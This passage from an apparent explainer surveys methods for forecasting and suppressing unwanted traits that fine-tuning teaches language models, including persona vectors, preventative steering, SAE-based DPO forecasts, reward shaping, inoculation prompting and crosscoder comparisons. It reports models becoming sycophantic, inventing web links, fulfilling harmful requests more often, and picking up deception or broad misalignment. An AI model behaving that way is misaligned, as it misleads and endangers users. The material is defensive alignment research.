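The projection is how far a reply's activations lie along the persona vector. Suppose the friendly replies in the running example average 3 along the sycophancy vector, and the model's own replies to the same messages average 1. The expected shift is +2, towards more sycophancy. The company subtracts the model's own average because examples no more flattering than the model's own replies give it nothing new to learn. The same calculation for a single example helps the company decide whether to remove it. According to the textbook, this catches problems that content filters based on language models miss.

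The company can't tell from a shift of +2 how often the trained model will give in to users unless it compares earlier forecasts with the results of actual training runs. It also has to choose the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses eight persona vectors to compare two training sets that implant the same false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for every fact, and the method could not have flagged any problem outside the eight traits.

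Persona vectors seem durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the model after post-training. A provider might therefore be able to use one set of vectors for many customised versions of a model.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. In preventative steering, the company adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. If the vector already makes the model flatter users, for example, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to reproduce flattering replies. Once the vector is removed, the model should flatter users less than it would after ordinary training.

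Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi recommended this over subtracting the vector at run time because it preserved general knowledge better. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also left refusals intact. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Ordinary training raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results of the strongest steering and how often the models fulfilled harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

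| Model | Unwanted trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, ordinary training | Harmful requests fulfilled, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
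| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented the models from learning the traits. Steering against hallucination affected refusals far more than it affected hallucination. In this case that was an improvement, probably because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed between safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, but the HarmBench result didn't change.

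These are single runs on data chosen to teach the trait, so a company whose data contain only occasional flattery might get better results. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed in any run, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals.

### What separates chosen from rejected replies

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to forecast what a model will learn without choosing the traits first. They studied Dolci, a public training set from the Allen Institute for AI, whose preference part has about 260,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example replies to get a starting model, then applied DPO with the preference pairs. Their forecast uses only the starting model and the pairs:

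1. Train an SAE with about 65,000 features and group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 clusters.
2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups according to which clusters are active in either reply.
3. For each pair and cluster, count the features active in only the chosen reply, subtract those active in only the rejected reply, and divide by the number of features in the cluster.
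4. Compare the average score in each group of pairs with the average in the rest of the data, and keep the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the dataset.

Suppose a cluster for refusals has 20 features, and on average 2 are active only in the chosen reply and 6 only in the rejected one. The score is then (2 − 6)/20 = −0.2. If the average score in the rest of the data is 0.05, the difference is −0.25, and DPO should make refusals rarer in that kind of conversation. This comparison removes general effects, such as chosen replies activating more features because they are longer. The second step ignores which reply was chosen, because sorting pairs by the difference being tested would make the test circular.

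A second version of the method starts by clustering features that are active in similar prompts. It then compares the chosen and rejected replies to prompts that strongly activate a cluster. This can distinguish data that encourage refusing dangerous requests from data that encourage refusing harmless ones. In both versions, a language model describes the clusters so that a person can browse the results.

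### How well the forecast did

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared each cluster's activity in the model's replies to Dolci prompts before and after training. The forecast for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (an R² of 0.9). For particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. They expected the second figure to be lower because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

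The 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the researchers scored the forecast with the same SAE features they used to make it, on prompts from the same dataset. The SAE explains 83% of the variance in activations on the preference data, so a change in the other 17% would be missing from both the forecast and the result. The main results also don't compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as one based on word counts or on a language model's summary of a few hundred pairs.

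The finding about safeguards is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the SAE. The method showed that many of Dolci's chosen replies comply with unsafe requests. Standard safety tests then confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also became less safe after DPO, though the largest was trained on a different preference set. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training seems to have made them more compliant in general.

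A company that bought or downloaded such a dataset to improve its assistant's style would want to know this before training. But it might not need an SAE to find out, because in some of the pairs the rejected reply is a one-line refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", which a text search would find.

Some of the narrower forecasts, such as those about praising nonsensical physics questions and inventing web links on sensitive topics, would be harder to make by searching. Both behaviours increased after DPO. However, Bhalla and colleagues picked these as some of the most striking examples, so they don't show how often narrow forecasts are wrong.

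Bhalla and colleagues thank "the broader team at Goodfire", a company that has put interpretability tools into production with the retailer Rakuten. Three of the researchers also worked on Goodfire's report about that project. Goodfire stands to gain if AI developers decide such tools are worth paying for, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Training as a reweighting of the starting model

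Knowing what the data encourage is useful only if the company can do something about it. Bhalla and colleagues start from a known result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising departure from the starting model π₀. The best possible outcome is

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × exp( r / β )

where β sets the size of the penalty. Training therefore doesn't build new replies from nothing. It multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

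If the reward combines several concepts, such as accuracy and cheerfulness, the factor splits into one score c for each:

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × c₁^(1/β) × c₂^(1/β) × …

For example, the starting model might give a plain reply with probability 0.8 and a cheerful one with probability 0.2. The two are equally accurate, so the accuracy score cancels. Their cheerfulness scores are 0.2 and 0.8. With β at 0.5, each cheerfulness score is squared and multiplied by the reply's starting probability, which gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 for the plain reply and 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 for the cheerful one. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so the model now gives the cheerful reply most of the time.

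To keep the accuracy and drop the cheerfulness, the company has to remove one factor from the product, which Bhalla and colleagues call explaining the concept away. They describe four ways to do it:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or just the tokens, that express the concept.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model to express the concept during training, for instance "write with bright, upbeat enthusiasm". The company deletes this instruction afterwards. As the instruction already accounts for the cheerfulness, the weights don't have to.
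- Steering does the same with a vector, as in preventative steering.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of the concept score s from the reward, so that the new reward is r − λs.

In DPO, reward shaping adds λ × [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] to the quantity that training increases, where s is a reply's score for a concept such as cheerfulness. If λ is 2 and the chosen reply scores 1 higher for cheerfulness, the quantity starts at 2 instead of 0. The pair's initial pull on the weights then falls from 0.5 to 0.12, because the loss is computed as if the model had already largely learned the preference. If the chosen reply scores 1 lower, the pull rises to 0.88. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which cheerfulness can't explain the choice. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens the concept instead.

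The formula assumes the concepts are independent, which they often aren't. It also describes the ideal result of training, which one pass through a dataset may not reach.

### What worked on formatting, cheerfulness and refusals

DPO on Dolci made replies more heavily formatted, with more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. This is a convenient test because a text search can count them. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting at a time and measured

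recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

A recovery of 100% means that DPO no longer increased the formatting. Token filtering and reward shaping recovered the most while largely preserving accuracy on general tests, though results depended heavily on which tool detected the formatting. Nearly every method also changed things it did not target. For example, a filter for one kind of formatting usually reduced the others as well, because its probe had learned to detect formatting in general. SAE features were more selective but weaker overall, perhaps because the SAE had split bold text into several features for different contexts.

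To test the interventions on broader traits, the researchers rewrote about 5% of Dolci's replies and preference pairs to be cheerful, formal, overconfident or unwilling to take sides, or to mention goblins throughout. Training on the altered data made the model express these traits, and the interventions substantially reduced them. Token filtering was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness that aren't tied to particular words, while steering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting were more consistent.

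The cheerfulness vector was far better at detecting the trait than at producing it. It separated cheerful replies from neutral ones with an F1 score of 0.96, but replies steered with it at run time averaged only 0.55 out of 2 for cheerfulness. A vector too weak to steer a finished assistant may therefore still be useful as a score during training.

For refusals, the researchers wanted to reverse the loss of safeguards without making the model refuse harmless requests. Only reward shaping did this fairly consistently across all four models. Reward shaping with a larger λ can make refusals stronger than the data would, whereas filtering can only stop a model from learning something. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering on the rejected replies worked better than steering on the chosen ones, which partly backfired because the trained model responded less to the refusal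 vector, as if it had learned to counteract that vector.

The narrow behaviours were much harder to prevent. The table gives the result of the best intervention for each, measured on 100 prompts.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | With the best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark that a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
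| Invented web links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and most of the increase remained. Removing the 0.3% of pairs most closely related to the fan fiction did not help. The researchers found many more examples of fan fiction in the data for the earlier supervised training, so the model may already have learned the habit.

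General sycophancy also hardly responded. The starting model was already very sycophantic, and Dolci contained few clearly sycophantic replies outside physics. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO but no lower, and eventually reduced accuracy. The company that wants a warm assistant that disagrees when necessary should therefore not expect to remove existing deference by reshaping preference data that contain few examples of it. It would need to add pairs in which the chosen reply corrects the user.

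### Training in a personality

Shaping worked better for tone. Bhalla and colleagues made a persona vector for playfulness and used it to reward playful replies throughout DPO. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 4, with the ordinary DPO model fixed at 0. As λ rose from 1 to 32, playfulness increased steadily, while scores on general tests fell roughly linearly. The researchers consider the loss slight even when playfulness was fairly high.

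They also rewarded a poetic tone in only part of the data, about 6,400 pairs of creative writing (2.4% of the total). The model's stories and poems became more metaphorical, while its other replies were nearly identical to those of the ordinary model. On a creative writing test that compares models in pairs, it gained 40 Elo points, or about a 56% win rate against the ordinary model. Its average score on 17 other tests didn't change.

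The pairs already differed slightly in tone, and shaping used those differences, so nobody had to write playful or poetic examples. A company with plenty of general preference data but few examples of its house style could find this very useful, particularly if it wants a tone only in certain kinds of conversation. However, the main results don't include the obvious alternatives, which are a system prompt with an instruction to be playful and ordinary training on playful examples.

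### Prompts, ablation and adapters

Inoculation prompting is attractive because it needs no vector, SAE or other knowledge of the model's internals. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the method reduced emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad examples) by 75% to 90%. But the prompt has to make the model show the unwanted trait, which is difficult if the model refuses or doesn't follow instructions well.

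The suppressed trait can also come back after training. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, or even told the model to do the opposite, sometimes triggered it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another finding, that inoculation made 2 of 6 models more compliant with explicit requests for the behaviour it should have prevented. A company that inoculated its assistant against flattery would need to check whether the assistant starts flattering users who write "please don't flatter me".

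Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. It finds a set of directions for the unwanted concept, then removes the residual stream's components along them during training, so the model can't use the concept to fit the examples. Tam did the same at run time with a partisan direction, whereas a model trained with CAFT runs without the ablation.

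Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine experiments where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as writing in French and giving harmful advice. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting each balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than CAFT did. In the three experiments where no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait, inoculation prompting was among the worst methods, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering succeeded in two of the three.

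The researchers' own method did at least as well as the others, and it doesn't require locating anything in the model. They train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, keep it attached but frozen while they train a second adapter on the real task, and then discard the first. The confidence intervals are wide, and variants that kept more of the wanted trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less. Still, if an ordinary adapter can replace a persona vector during training, the vector's main advantage there is that it takes fewer resources to make.

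### Forecasts that use no internals

A company could also run a short trial and extrapolate from it. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's final score from 14 statistics about the data, such as its size and repetitiveness, and 10 measurements from the first 100 training steps. On 370 new runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the actual score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

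The predictor learned from more than 1,300 training runs, which took about 3,900 processor-hours at the paper's rough figure of 3 per run. In the paper's example, predicting failures saves about 11 hours for every ten candidate runs, so a provider would need about 3,500 candidates to save as much processor time as those runs used. The method also forecasts only scores that were measured in the earlier runs, so it would not reveal that a dataset weakens refusals unless those runs included a refusal test.

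Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast how far a trait spreads beyond the subject of the training data. They need a trained model, but only its behaviour on that subject:

z(rate elsewhere) = a + b × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a is −1 and b is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions should give them to about 31% of questions on the other subject. The researchers fitted these lines on four models and used them to predict the fifth's results. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy.

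For sycophancy, the rate in other subjects was close to the rate in the original subject. A model that flatters in 40% of its answers about law should do so in about 40% of those about medicine or finance, so the company could estimate the spread by testing one subject. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice, even when the model had learned it equally well on the original subject, but barely changed the spread of sycophancy.

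### Finding side effects after training

Sometimes a customer gets a model that another company has already fine-tuned, but not the training data. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for side effects of fine-tuning in such cases by comparing the model with its original version. They run both on general text and train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models. They estimate whether fine-tuning made each feature stronger or weaker, have a language model describe the features that changed, and sort the descriptions into categories.

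In their main test, the researchers made three models forget hazardous knowledge about weapons and used MNEME to predict which school and university subjects the models would get worse at. They report that its predictions were 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guesses, although the paper's introduction gives the maximum as 95%.

The results were weaker for a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. MNEME's accuracy for affected subjects was 92%, but it identified only 63% of those that got worse. For changes in behaviour such as deception, the paper gives an accuracy of 68% in its results and 50% in its introduction.

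MNEME also needs the weights of both models and a new crosscoder, trained on about 200 million tokens, for each comparison. If the customer already knows which subjects or values it cares about, testing them directly is easier and more reliable. The strongest reason to use MNEME is to find changes nobody thought to test for, such as deception in a model trained to write code, but its accuracy was lowest on those.
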